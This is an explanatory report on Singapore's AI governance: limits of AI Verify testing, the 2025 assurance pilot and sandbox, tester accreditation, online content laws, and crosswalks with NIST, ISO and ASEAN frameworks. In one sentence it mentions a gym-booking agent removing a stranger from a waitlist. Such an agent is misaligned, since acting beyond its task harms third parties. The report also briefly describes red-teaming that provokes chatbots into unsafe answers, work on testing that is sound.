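Testers can look only for problems that someone has thought of. The fairness test compares the groups that the bank selects, so a bank that checks for differences by gender may miss differences by nationality. The five risks in the January kit suit a customer-service chatbot, but they do not cover whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, which takes specialist evaluations. Red-teaming can uncover some unexpected problems, but a tester would have been unlikely to check whether a gym-booking agent would remove a stranger from a waitlist.

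Results can also go out of date. The January kit concentrates on testing before launch, but afterwards the bank may add new documents to its chatbot, or the supplier may update the underlying model. Either change could introduce a fault that the tests had ruled out. The example AI Verify report names the model file and the test data, which helps a reader work out what the company tested, but a file name does not prove that customers are using the same version. Both starter kits cover monitoring and retesting, but they are voluntary, so the company decides how often to do either.

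For anyone with reason to distrust the company, the most serious weakness is that it controls what it submits. The bank picks the model, the data, the groups and the measure of fairness. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that the user first designs the pages of the report, which determines the tests and checks the toolkit needs. The foundation supplies standard templates and recognises only unmodified reports as AI Verify reports. But a bank can still test its best-behaved model and leave out the one that customers complain about, or test five versions and publish the most flattering result.

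An accredited outside tester could make some of these choices instead of the bank, but the bank would still decide which system to submit for testing.

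## Who carries out the tests, and who checks the testers?

A bank that wants its chatbot tested independently can hire a private testing firm. The AI Verify Foundation has matched companies with such firms since 2025, and in October 2026 it accredited the first five. The same foundation helps write the tests, find customers for the testers and decide which testers to trust.

### The AI Verify Foundation

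Singapore's communications ministry announced the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. It was meant to draw on open-source developers around the world to build AI testing tools, according to TechNode Global's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023). Two years later it had about 200 member organisations.

IMDA owns the AI Verify Foundation and helps set its direction as a premier member, alongside mostly American technology companies. Because of this ownership, the foundation is closer to a government programme with corporate advisers than to an independent standards body. Access to officials is one reason general members join. In the foundation's *What our general members say*, the software company Adobe describes partnering with government bodies such as IMDA as an opportunity to share ideas.

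### Can companies bias the tests they help to write?

Google and Microsoft are premier members, sell models that other companies build into their products, and advised on the October starter kit for testing agents. They could gain from this without falsifying anything, by arguing to leave out a risk that their products handle badly or to use a measure on which they score well. An honest tester who followed the kit would then miss the fault. For example, if a model leaks customers' data mainly when people mix two languages in one sentence, a kit with only English tests would probably not reveal the leak.

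The usual reply is that good tests need the companies' expertise. Developers have seen their systems fail in ways that an official might not imagine, and a company that deploys a chatbot knows which errors would hurt its customers. Inside knowledge also helps people who attack a system to test it. For example, the testing firm Advai improved its attacks on Checkmate's scam-checking service because it knew how each step of the system passed work to the next.

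The companies also face some checks. The toolkit's code is open, so outsiders can look for gaps. The companies compete with one another, and the testing firms among the advisers would earn more from demanding tests than from easy ones. These checks don't help much where all the developers share an interest, such as keeping tests cheap.

The reply is convincing about how to test, but much less convincing about what result is good enough, because a developer's expertise gives it no special right to decide how much risk the public should accept. The conflict has done limited damage so far because Singapore's tools mostly let the company that deploys the system set the pass mark. It would become more serious if a regulator or treaty body adopted the same tests and added a pass mark.

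### What happened in the 2025 pilot

IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how outside firms could test generative AI applications. They paired 17 organisations that deploy such applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore, and the rest from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States.

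Each application had to be in use or planned for launch, and an organisation other than its builder or deployer had to test it. The testers ran technical tests on the whole application, not just the model inside it. Twelve of the 17 applications served the deployer's own staff. Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content.

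Changi General Hospital submitted an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. The testing firm Softserve first planned to compare the final summary with a medical expert's version. But a summary of a colonoscopy report can get nearly everything right and still be useless if it miscounts the polyps, so Softserve added two tests. One compared the facts that the application extracted with the expert's list of facts. The other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to check the application's recommendation. If the final advice was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the application had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines.

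Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to provoke unsafe answers, while Guardrails AI invented different kinds of traveller and generated questions they might ask. One measure was how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

The testers' most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 projects, was finding realistic test data. Historical records were scarce, and some needed new labels from an expert before testers could use them. Five projects had trouble with slow or limited connections to the application. Another five had trouble with confidentiality, which sometimes meant that testers could not get access to data or even to the application. In three projects, the application gave different answers to the same question, so the testers struggled to repeat their results.

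Choosing the tests also took so long that little time remained to run them. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a chatbot fails on 1 in 100 questions, 300 random questions have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 3%.

Testers can get this arithmetic wrong. In a guest article for the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a 1-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence. The chance that *n* random prompts all miss such a failure is 0.9999ⁿ. For 10,000 prompts that is 37%, so the tester would catch the failure only 63% of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. The corrected figure strengthens Mohiuddin's broader point that testers should deliberately generate unusual cases instead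 of relying on brute force.

The foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot:

- Decide which risks matter for the particular application before testing.
- Expect to create test data, because suitable data rarely exists.
- Test the steps inside an application as well as its final output.
- Use language models to judge answers where necessary, but check their judgements against those of human experts.

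This advice is sensible, but the pilot could not show how safe the 17 applications were. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. The pilot also did not measure whether testing made the applications safer.

### The sandbox that followed

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox turned the pilot into a permanent scheme. It began on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), and companies and testers can join whenever they are ready. The sandbox also covers agents. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that sector regulators can use it to try out their own testing guidelines on real applications.

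In its sandbox, AI Verify Foundation introduces a company to a tester, advises it on what to test and gives it a chance to share what it learns. The Foundation offers neither a software environment nor regulatory approval. The word "sandbox" can mislead because software developers use it for an isolated computing environment, and financial regulators use it for a period of relaxed rules.

By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13 and GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) starts its count in February 2025. Thirteen applications in ten months is few compared with the chatbots and agents companies launched in that time, but some of the 13 carried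 serious risks. One chatbot gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis and medication doses, and another offers emotional support to children.

### How the foundation accredits testers

The pilot's participants had asked for an accreditation scheme, and Teo announced one on 18 May 2026. Teo said companies that want to test their AI "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" (Nurdianah Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). Anyone could claim to be an AI testing firm, and a bank without its own specialists had little way to judge whether a firm was good.

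The foundation's technical assessment under the AI Tester Accreditation Programme compares the services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's January starter kit. The foundation also looks at the firm's track record, whether it has the staff and systems to do the work, and whether its finances are sustainable.

The first five accredited firms, named on 14 October, are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's Ng Cher Pong stressed that the foundation recognises each firm for specific competencies. A firm might be qualified to check a chatbot's accuracy but not to run test attacks on a payments agent, so the bank should check what its tester's accreditation covers.

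Accreditation lasts one year, which suits a field where methods quickly become outdated. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that a test covers only agreed risks at one point in time, and that the customer remains responsible for any remaining risk.

All five firms, counting PwC as one, had been testers in the 2025 pilot. This is partly reassuring, because the foundation had seen them test real applications, but the foundation was also judging firms it had worked with and, in some cases, introduced to clients. Resaro describes itself as the foundation's partner, and in the pilot's report one of its staff called for formal accreditation. The foundation charges no fee, so it has no direct financial reason to approve a weak applicant, but it wants the testing industry to grow.

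Firms must also show a commitment to business activity in Singapore, a criterion that has more to do with economic policy than with competence. It makes sense for a programme meant to build a local industry, but an international body choosing testers would have no reason to copy it.

### Comparison with ordinary laboratories

Laboratories that test water, toys or steel usually seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Software-testing laboratories can also be accredited, and Standards Malaysia (2026) lists one whose accreditation runs until 2031. Like Singapore's programme, laboratory accreditation covers a defined scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure bacteria.

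ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to compare results with each other where possible, often through *proficiency tests*. An organiser might send the same water sample to 20 laboratories and see which report the right amount of lead. The published criteria for Singapore's programme include no such test. The foundation could create one by building a chatbot with hidden faults, such as a wrong loan fee and a way to extract another customer's balance, and checking which faults each firm finds. Participants in the pilot wanted two testers to reach the same outcome on the same system. A proficiency test would show how close the firms are to that, which an assessment of their documents and past work cannot do.

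The standard also requires suitable methods and *traceable* measurements. A laboratory's scale, for instance, must have a documented chain of calibrations back to a recognised standard of mass. AI testing has no comparable reference standard. Even common terms can mean different things, as the pilot showed with "faithfulness", a measure of how well an answer matches its source documents. Some testers count an answer as faithful only if the documents support it, while others require only that the documents don't contradict it. If the bank's chatbot invents a closing time for a branch and the documents never mention opening hours, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

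The programme partly meets this requirement, since it compares a firm's services with published guidelines. But ten of the pilot's testers used their own proprietary platforms, and some did not want to reveal much about their methods, which makes it harder for others to repeat their results. Singapore's proposed standard for testing generative AI could help. It is meant partly to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

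Under ISO/IEC 17025, even a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if it manages the risks to its impartiality. Singapore's programme is for firms that sell testing as a service, so the tester is normally a separate company from the client. But the programme's published criteria contain no explicit rule on conflicts of interest. A firm could advise the bank on its chatbot's safeguards and then test them, which would give it a reason to judge its own work leniently.

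Organisations that certify how companies manage AI already face a stricter rule. The standard ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from giving company-specific advice as a consultancy service, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies. The foundation could adopt a similar rule, but few firms can test AI well, and the same specialists are often the best people to advise on repairs. Barring firms from doing both for the same client within, say, two years would preserve most of the benefit.

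Ordinary accreditation also helps with work across borders, because national accreditation bodies recognise one another's decisions through an international arrangement. PECB, a certification company, describes this arrangement for Britain's accreditation body. Singapore has its own national body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, but the AI Verify Foundation runs the tester programme separately. A buyer in Germany or China can consider the foundation's accreditation but is not obliged to.

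### Testing software without its source code

Some companies will not show a tester how their product works. ST Engineering, a Singapore defence and engineering group, plans to set up a Transparency Centre in 2027 that could still examine these products. Chee reports that the centre will check the software and firmware in humanoid robots, drones and robotaxis for hidden weaknesses, in addition to the manufacturer's own checks. ST Engineering can do this without the *source code*, the version of a program that people write and read.

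Analysts can translate parts of a finished program back into a readable form, or run it in isolation and watch which files it opens and which computers it contacts. They might discover, for instance, that a drone sends its location to an undisclosed server. These methods reveal less about an AI model inside the drone, because the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that contain no readable instructions. To find out whether the drone mistakes a child for a traffic cone, a tester would still have to show it many examples of both.

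The centre will also face its own conflict of interest. ST Engineering makes drones and autonomous vehicles, so a rival manufacturer may hesitate to let it take apart a new product.

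## Where does Singapore use binding law instead of guidance?

Unlike the Model Frameworks, Singapore's laws on online content carry penalties. Since 2019 Parliament has passed five main laws that let officials order people and companies to correct, remove or block online content, including content made with AI. A social media company that ignores an order to block a post in Singapore can be fined S$1 million (about US$780,000). IMDA, which drafts the voluntary AI frameworks, also helps enforce some of these laws.

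### Five laws on online content

| Law | What triggers an order | What officials can order | Maximum penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) | A false statement of fact, if a minister thinks an order is in the public interest | Correction, removal or blocking | Individuals: S$20,000, 12 months in prison, or both. Platforms: S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day if they persist after conviction |
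| Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2022 | Seriously harmful content, such as encouragement of suicide | Blocking in Singapore | Platforms: S$1 million |
| Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | Reasonable suspicion of certain crimes, or signs that someone is preparing a scam or cyberattack | Removal of posts and apps, restriction of accounts, blocking of websites, new anti-scam measures | Platforms: S$1 million, rising to S$10 million |
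| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | A realistic fake of a candidate during an election | Removal or blocking | Social media companies: S$1 million. Others: S$1,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | Harm to a particular victim, such as stalking | Removal of content, restriction of accounts, disclosure of an abuser's identity | Blocking in Singapore or removal from app stores |

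POFMA gives ministers the most discretion. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2019) lets a minister make someone post a correction even if that person had no reason to think the statement was false. Knowingly spreading a harmful falsehood is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten if the person uses a bot or fake account to spread it faster. Someone who disputes a correction order must ask the minister to cancel it before appealing to the High Court, and must usually obey it in the meantime.

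The 2022 law, which amended the Broadcasting Act, targets harms including suicide, self-harm, cyberbullying and threats to racial and religious harmony, according to Privacy World. Large platforms also have ongoing duties, which include content moderation, tools for reporting posts and limits on harmful advertisements to children (Koh 2026, *OSRA, OCHA, POHA*).

The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police act before a crime happens. In *Second Reading of the Online Criminal Harms Bill*, Teo (2023) gave the example of scammers who create thousands of blank websites with addresses similar to those of real organisations. The blank sites are harmless, but victims may fall for them within minutes once the scammers add content. The police can therefore have internet providers block the sites before then.

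The police have used the Online Criminal Harms Act against Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025), scammers had been using images and videos of senior officeholders in fake advertisements and accounts. On 24 September 2025 the police gave Meta until 30 September to introduce countermeasures. Scams impersonating those officeholders fell, but scammers switched to impersonating other people. In January 2026 the police issued another directive that covered more people and required stronger facial recognition, according to the ministry's follow-up announcement (2026).

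Singapore has since tightened the rules on scams. Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026) reports new codes for messaging, social media and e-commerce services, which must comply by 31 January 2027. In September, The Star's *Online account mules face jail under Singapore's new anti-scam laws* (2026) reported a tenfold increase in the maximum fine. Reported scam cases on the services under the earlier codes fell by about 37% between 2024 and 2025, although banks and the police were also fighting scams then.

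The 2025 act focuses most on individual victims. It created an Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026). The act covers 13 kinds of harm, and the commission is starting with five: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, harassment, stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them). Victims of these five can also sue the person who posted the content, the administrator of the group that hosted it, or the platform.

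### A deepfake three days before an election

Suppose an AI-generated video appears three days before polling day and falsely shows a parliamentary candidate promising to raise taxes.

Singapore's 2024 act on online election advertising bans a fake video of a candidate if it counts as such advertising and is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it. The ban applies whether the video helps or hurts the candidate. Small edits can also break the law. In one example from the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), someone inserts a long pause between two sentences a candidate really said.

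The candidate and the authorities could respond as follows:

1. The candidate asks the Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, to act. Knowingly making a false declaration in this request is an offence, which gives the officer some reason to believe it before experts have examined the video.
2. The Returning Officer orders the person who posted the video to take it down, or orders the platform to block it in Singapore.
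3. Prosecutors can charge the person who posted it, and can charge the platform if it disobeys without a reasonable excuse.
4. Officials can also use POFMA to attach a correction to the video. Ministers cannot use their POFMA powers during a general election, but civil servants whom they appointed beforehand can.

The bill sets no deadline in hours for the Returning Officer to decide or for a platform to comply, so the video could come down the same afternoon or stay up until polling day. The six days Meta had for its anti-scam measures would be too long here, though blocking one video takes much less work than building a new detection system.

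The ban also has gaps. It applies only from the formal start of the election to the close of polling, and private messages between individuals are exempt. It does not cover people who aren't candidates (Mothership, 2024), so a fake video of a retired prime minister endorsing someone would be legal under this act. Officials could still order a correction under POFMA if the video contained a false statement of fact.

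### Why content gets laws and AI models get guidance

The laws mostly deal with harms that officials can recognise and companies can act on. For example, a victim can point to an intimate image, and Facebook can remove it. By contrast, a model that could help someone build a weapon may look harmless until specialists test it, and they may disagree about the results.

The government is less willing to rely on voluntary action where it thinks it understands the problem. In the 2023 speech, Teo welcomed platforms' own safety measures but said that companies design them for users worldwide, not for Singapore's circumstances. Where Singapore needed more, she said, it was better to require it by law than "to leave things to chance". Critics of the Model Frameworks could make much the same argument about AI developers.

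The act Teo was presenting also shows how a government can legislate while methods are still changing. Its codes of practice specify the results a platform must achieve, and the police can update them as scammers change tactics. The police can also order a platform to adopt a particular measure if it becomes urgent. Law minister Edwin Tong said more broadly in July 2026 that Singapore no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies, according to CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026). Uncertainty about AI testing is therefore a better reason to keep technical details out of a statute than to have no statute.

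### Does Singapore legislate to protect its rulers?

A less flattering explanation is that the government passes binding laws where its political control is at stake. POFMA is the best evidence. Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) defines the public interest to include preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. A minister can order a correction without a victim coming forward, even when the claim is about that minister's own work.

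Before the law passed, Human Rights Watch and other groups warned that ministers could use it against critics. The first order, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had questioned the government's role in state investment companies. A month later Teo, then manpower minister, used the law against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party over its posts about employment.

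The government defends POFMA by saying that a correction leaves the original post online and that a court can overturn the order. That makes POFMA milder than ordinary censorship, though ministers can also order removal. Under the 2019 bill, a judge could cancel a correction order if the statement was true or was an opinion, if it did not come from the person who received the order, or if compliance was technically impossible. These narrow grounds did not include disagreement with the minister's view of the public interest.

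The election law is harder to classify. *Singapore passes law banning false digital depictions of election candidates* (2024), from The Online Citizen, a news site often critical of the government, says only that the law "claims to safeguard the electoral process". Chin's *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections* (2024) quotes Teo calling it a "carefully calibrated response". Opposition candidates can also use the law, and may need it more because they have fewer ways to publicise a denial. But the Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office, so an opposition candidate has to trust officials who work under a political rival.

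Political control explains much less about the other laws. Investment and job scams cost victims more than S$300 million in 2022, according to Teo's figures, which is reason enough for any government to act. Most victims of stalking and intimate image abuse have no connection to politics. The September 2025 directive to Meta protected senior officeholders first, but the police extended the protection to other people four months later.

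Singapore leaves chatbots' political answers to its general laws. A government concerned mainly with its own image might also have regulated what chatbots say about it, as China does. The Singapore government's interests probably explain why POFMA is so broad, but the practical difference between removing a post and judging a model better explains the lack of an AI statute.

### What followed Teo's comparison with aviation

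Teo said on 17 September 2026 that AI will need safeguards similar to those of civil aviation. The domestic measures she cited were AI Verify, the Singapore AISI and the Model Frameworks, none of which can stop a company from releasing a model. A manufacturer has to satisfy aviation regulators before a new airliner carries paying passengers, whereas AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) describes a plan to build AI safeguards alongside adoption. It was a good moment to propose a law, because five days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as Lee reports.

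No proposal for binding AI rules at home followed in the next two months. Balakrishnan's UN proposal later in September was for global safeguards (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). On 6 October the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). The next day it described its own trials of AI agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

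In November, Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a national registry where a bank, for example, could check who an AI agent represents and what it may do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but wanted to build on industry standards first and decide later whether Singapore needs a registry, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026). Meanwhile, the Monetary Authority is working with financial firms on a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's address system could identify agents.

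### Could Singapore legislate for an AI agreement?

For four of the five laws, Parliament took between three and just over eight weeks from a bill's introduction to its passage:

| Law | Introduced | Passed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| POFMA | 1 April 2019 | 8 May 2019 | 37 |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | 8 May 2023 | 5 July 2023 | 58 |
| Election deepfake ban | 9 September 2024 | 15 October 2024 | 36 |
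| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | 15 October 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 21 |

Putting a law into effect takes longer. POFMA came into force almost five months after it passed, and the Online Safety Commission opened nearly eight months after Parliament approved it. A testing laboratory that handles frontier models would probably need at least as long to hire staff and secure its premises.

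None of the five laws requires a developer to submit a frontier model for testing. The nearest powers are in the Online Criminal Harms Act, which defines an online service very broadly (Singapore Statutes Online, *Online Criminal Harms Act 2023*, 2023). If criminals used a chatbot app to run scams, the police could probably have it removed from Singapore's app stores. They can also demand information from foreign companies, but only if they reasonably suspect that someone has committed a crime the act covers. A dangerous model that nobody has yet misused would not meet that condition.

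Parliament could require developers to give the Singapore AISI access to their models before release, without first deciding what counts as a pass. The statute could leave the choice of tests to a code of practice, as the anti-scam law leaves details to its codes.

Enforcement would be more difficult, because Singapore's strongest sanction against a foreign company is to shut it out of a small market. Meta will remove scam advertisements to stay in that market, but a frontier developer might leave rather than hand over its most valuable model. An international agreement could solve this problem if the United States and China required their own developers to submit models. Singapore would then only need a statute that authorises a laboratory to receive the models and sets penalties for leaking them.

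## How does Singapore get other countries to use its frameworks?

Singapore cannot require other countries to use its frameworks, so it has to persuade them. It matches AI Verify to better-known frameworks, helps write international standards, and works through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Forum of Small States at the United Nations. Other governments have copied some of its wording, but there is much less evidence that they rely on its tests.

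### The crosswalk with the American framework

A *crosswalk* is a table that matches items in one framework to items in another. In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF).

NIST divides the work of handling AI risks into four functions. For the bank's loan model, they would mean roughly this:

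- *Govern:* decide who may approve the model and who answers for its mistakes.
- *Map:* work out who will use the model, whom it could harm and which parts come from other companies.
- *Measure:* test the model, for example by comparing its errors across groups of applicants.
- *Manage:* use the results to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and keep checking it.

The functions contain 19 categories. IMDA and NIST went through AI Verify item by item and listed the items that would help a company achieve each category. A category can match many AI Verify items, and the same item can match several categories, as the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) explains in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*.

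One row in the crosswalk (NIST, 2023) covers MANAGE 3, the category for risks and benefits that come from other companies. The descriptions below follow the 2023 wording in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*.

| AI Verify items matched to MANAGE 3 | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 | Tell customers how it uses their personal data, including any involvement of outside firms |
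| Reproducibility 3.13 | Check a vendor's claim about accuracy against the bank's own test cases |
| Data Governance 8.1–8.3 | Check the quality of the data, record where it came from and follow data protection rules |
| Accountability 9.5 | Consider whether it needs an outside "black box" model, and find out how the vendor built it and where it performs poorly |

Suppose a vendor says its loan model is 95% accurate, but a bank tests it on 1,000 past loans and gets 91%. The bank records that result as evidence for AI Verify. If an American business partner later asks how the bank handles third-party risks under the NIST framework, the bank can send the same evidence.

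A company saves money by reusing evidence in this way. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported lower compliance costs as one of the intended benefits, and FPF also describes the aim but gives no figure. The saving is probably modest, because some rows are too broad to save much work. For instance, MEASURE 2, which covers evaluating a system for trustworthiness, matches items under all 11 of AI Verify's principles, so a company learns little from that row except that most of AI Verify is relevant.

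IMDA and NIST did not map AI Verify's software tests to the NIST framework, because the framework includes no software. A company can still use the tests to do some of what NIST suggests. For example, AI Verify's fairness test compares a system's performance across groups.

### What a match does not prove

The crosswalk does not commit either country to accept the other's test results. Under a *mutual recognition* agreement, an American authority would accept a Singaporean tester's report instead of requiring a new test. Accreditation bodies already recognise one another's decisions about ordinary laboratories in a similar way. The bank's American partner has made no such promise and can insist on its own test. NIST states in *Crosswalk Documents*, its public list of these mappings, that a listing does not imply endorsement or full coverage of either framework.

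Matching checks are also not necessarily equally strict, because neither framework sets a pass mark. The bank completes AI Verify's check on the vendor by documenting its test, even though the model fell short of the vendor's claim. Another bank following the NIST framework might reject the same model for missing its target, and it too would have addressed the matching item.

Crosswalks can also go out of date. The AI Verify Foundation renumbered many of its checks in 2025. The check on a vendor's accuracy claim is now 3.12, and there is no 3.13. Transparency 1.1 used to cover personal data but now covers telling people about the AI system. Anyone who uses the 2023 crosswalk with the current framework will look up the wrong checks.

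### Did the American link survive 2025?

The crosswalk dates from Joe Biden's presidency, and Donald Trump's return in January 2025 put it at some risk. One row concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, which the new administration was removing from federal policy. But NIST kept the crosswalk on its website and in May 2025 added another, NIST (2025), which covers its guidance on generative AI. Both were still listed there in June 2026.

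The newer crosswalk is much more detailed. It matches each of more than 200 actions that NIST suggests for generative AI to at least one AI Verify check, and usually to only one. This detail is still little evidence of strictness. Nine of the actions map to the same check, under which a company runs benchmarks and red-teaming, and people such as the product manager then decide whether the scores are acceptable.

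NIST names itself as the provider of the 2023 crosswalk, but names Singapore and IMDA as the provider of the 2025 one. Any user of the framework can submit a mapping, and NIST's staff check that it is accurate, contains no advertising and concerns a resource that is free to use. The list also includes mappings from Microsoft and from bodies in Japan and South Korea. The technical link therefore remains, but the 2025 listing is weak evidence that the American government wants to work with Singapore on testing.

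The new crosswalk may be better evidence of American influence on Singapore than of the reverse. The AI Verify Foundation released its updated framework on 29 May 2025, one day after the date NIST gives for the crosswalk. One updated outcome on "scientific integrity" in testing repeats an item from the NIST framework almost word for word. The two sets of guidance match closely partly because Singapore wrote its new checks with NIST's text at hand. That is sensible for a small country whose companies sell to Americans, but it means a long list of matches cannot show how many Americans have adopted anything from Singapore.

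### International standards

Singapore has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Companies can get certified under it, so a bank preparing for an audit could reuse some of its AI Verify documents.

The 11 principles only partly match the standard. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers nine areas of the standard. Three of them, including the company's AI policy and its resources, match only a section outside the principles called "Organisational Considerations". A bank that has worked through only the 11 principles would have to prepare those three areas separately. The foundation also lists a mapping to the G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI developers.

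An international standard for testing could achieve more than any mapping, because testers in different countries would follow the same method. ISO/IEC 42119-8, the proposed standard on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, is meant to provide that method. Enterprise Singapore says the standard builds on AI Verify, the January starter kit and the assurance sandbox.

The project was older than the April 2026 announcement suggested. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* shows that voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025. *Artificial intelligence*, from Germany's standards body DIN, dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025. ISO still lists it as under development, with a draft from the working group. It is planned as a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

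Its scope is limited to generative AI systems that take a written prompt and produce text, so it would suit the bank's chatbot but not an image generator. It would also miss much of what matters about a payments agent, whose most important output is a transfer of money.

Singapore cannot decide the final text alone. A joint working group of two international committees is responsible for it, and more than 35 national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, were due to attend the AI committee's April meeting in Singapore. Working with so many countries is slow, but it is also why ISO matters for Singapore's wider ambitions. If American and Chinese experts help to write a testing method, their governments will find it harder to dismiss the method as Singapore's own, though they could still reject a particular laboratory's results.

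### How closely does the ASEAN guide follow Singapore?

The clearest case of other governments borrowing from Singapore is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the region's digital ministers endorsed at a meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. According to ASEAN (2024), six of its ten members at the time had national AI policies. Singapore alone had issued 25 governance initiatives, so it had far more text to offer than its neighbours.

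ASEAN's guide on AI governance and ethics adopts the four headings of Singapore's 2020 Model Framework, slightly reworded, and the framework's three arrangements for human involvement. Two of the guide's six case studies come from the Singapore government. BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* notes that the guide also cites the AI Verify Foundation and a Singaporean certificate in AI ethics.

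The guide still differs from Singapore's framework. It sets out seven principles of ASEAN's own and also draws on documents from UNESCO and the European Union. It adds advice for governments on matters such as training workers and supporting start-ups, and proposes a regional working group, which Singapore now leads.

In 2025 ASEAN published a companion guide on generative AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Launch of Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, describes the guide's nine recommendations, which include testing and assurance, as generally similar to those in Singapore's 2024 framework. Singapore's Project Moonshot is one of the guide's four case studies, alongside others from Vietnam, Thailand and the consultancy Accenture (ASEAN, 2025).

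The ministers committed to little by endorsing these guides, since companies can ignore them and national law takes precedence. In 2024, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* argued that the first guide's effect would depend on how closely members referred to it in their own strategies. The Philippines planned to use its 2026 ASEAN chairmanship to propose a regional regulatory framework based on its own draft legislation, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. In September 2025, Trajano's *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* described the region's progress as "uneven yet gaining ground".

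### The Forum of Small States and its AI Playbook

Singapore helped found the Forum of Small States (FOSS) in New York in 1992 so that small countries could discuss common problems. The informal group has 108 members, more than half the membership of the United Nations. In 2022 Singapore added a digital branch, Digital FOSS, which runs one-week courses for officials and diplomats. More than 25 countries had taken part by September 2024.

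In May 2024 Singapore and Rwanda announced that they would lead work on an "AI Governance Playbook" for the group. The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states* reported that it would deal with the secure design, development, evaluation and use of AI. Teo presented the result that September at the UN's Summit of the Future, according to allAfrica. By then the word "Governance" had gone from the title, and most of IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) is about how to adopt AI:

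| Chapter | Main advice | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laying key building blocks | Train people and secure computing power and data | Switzerland co-founded a network for sharing supercomputers, data and expertise |
| Driving AI development and use | Concentrate on important industries and try AI in public services | Rwanda, with about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, uses chatbots to help call-centre nurses identify urgent cases |
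| Fostering a trusted environment | Use a governance framework, test systems and apply existing laws | New Zealand explained how its privacy law applies to AI |
| Forging global partnerships and cooperation | Share resources and speak together internationally | Slovakia presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI principles in 2019 |

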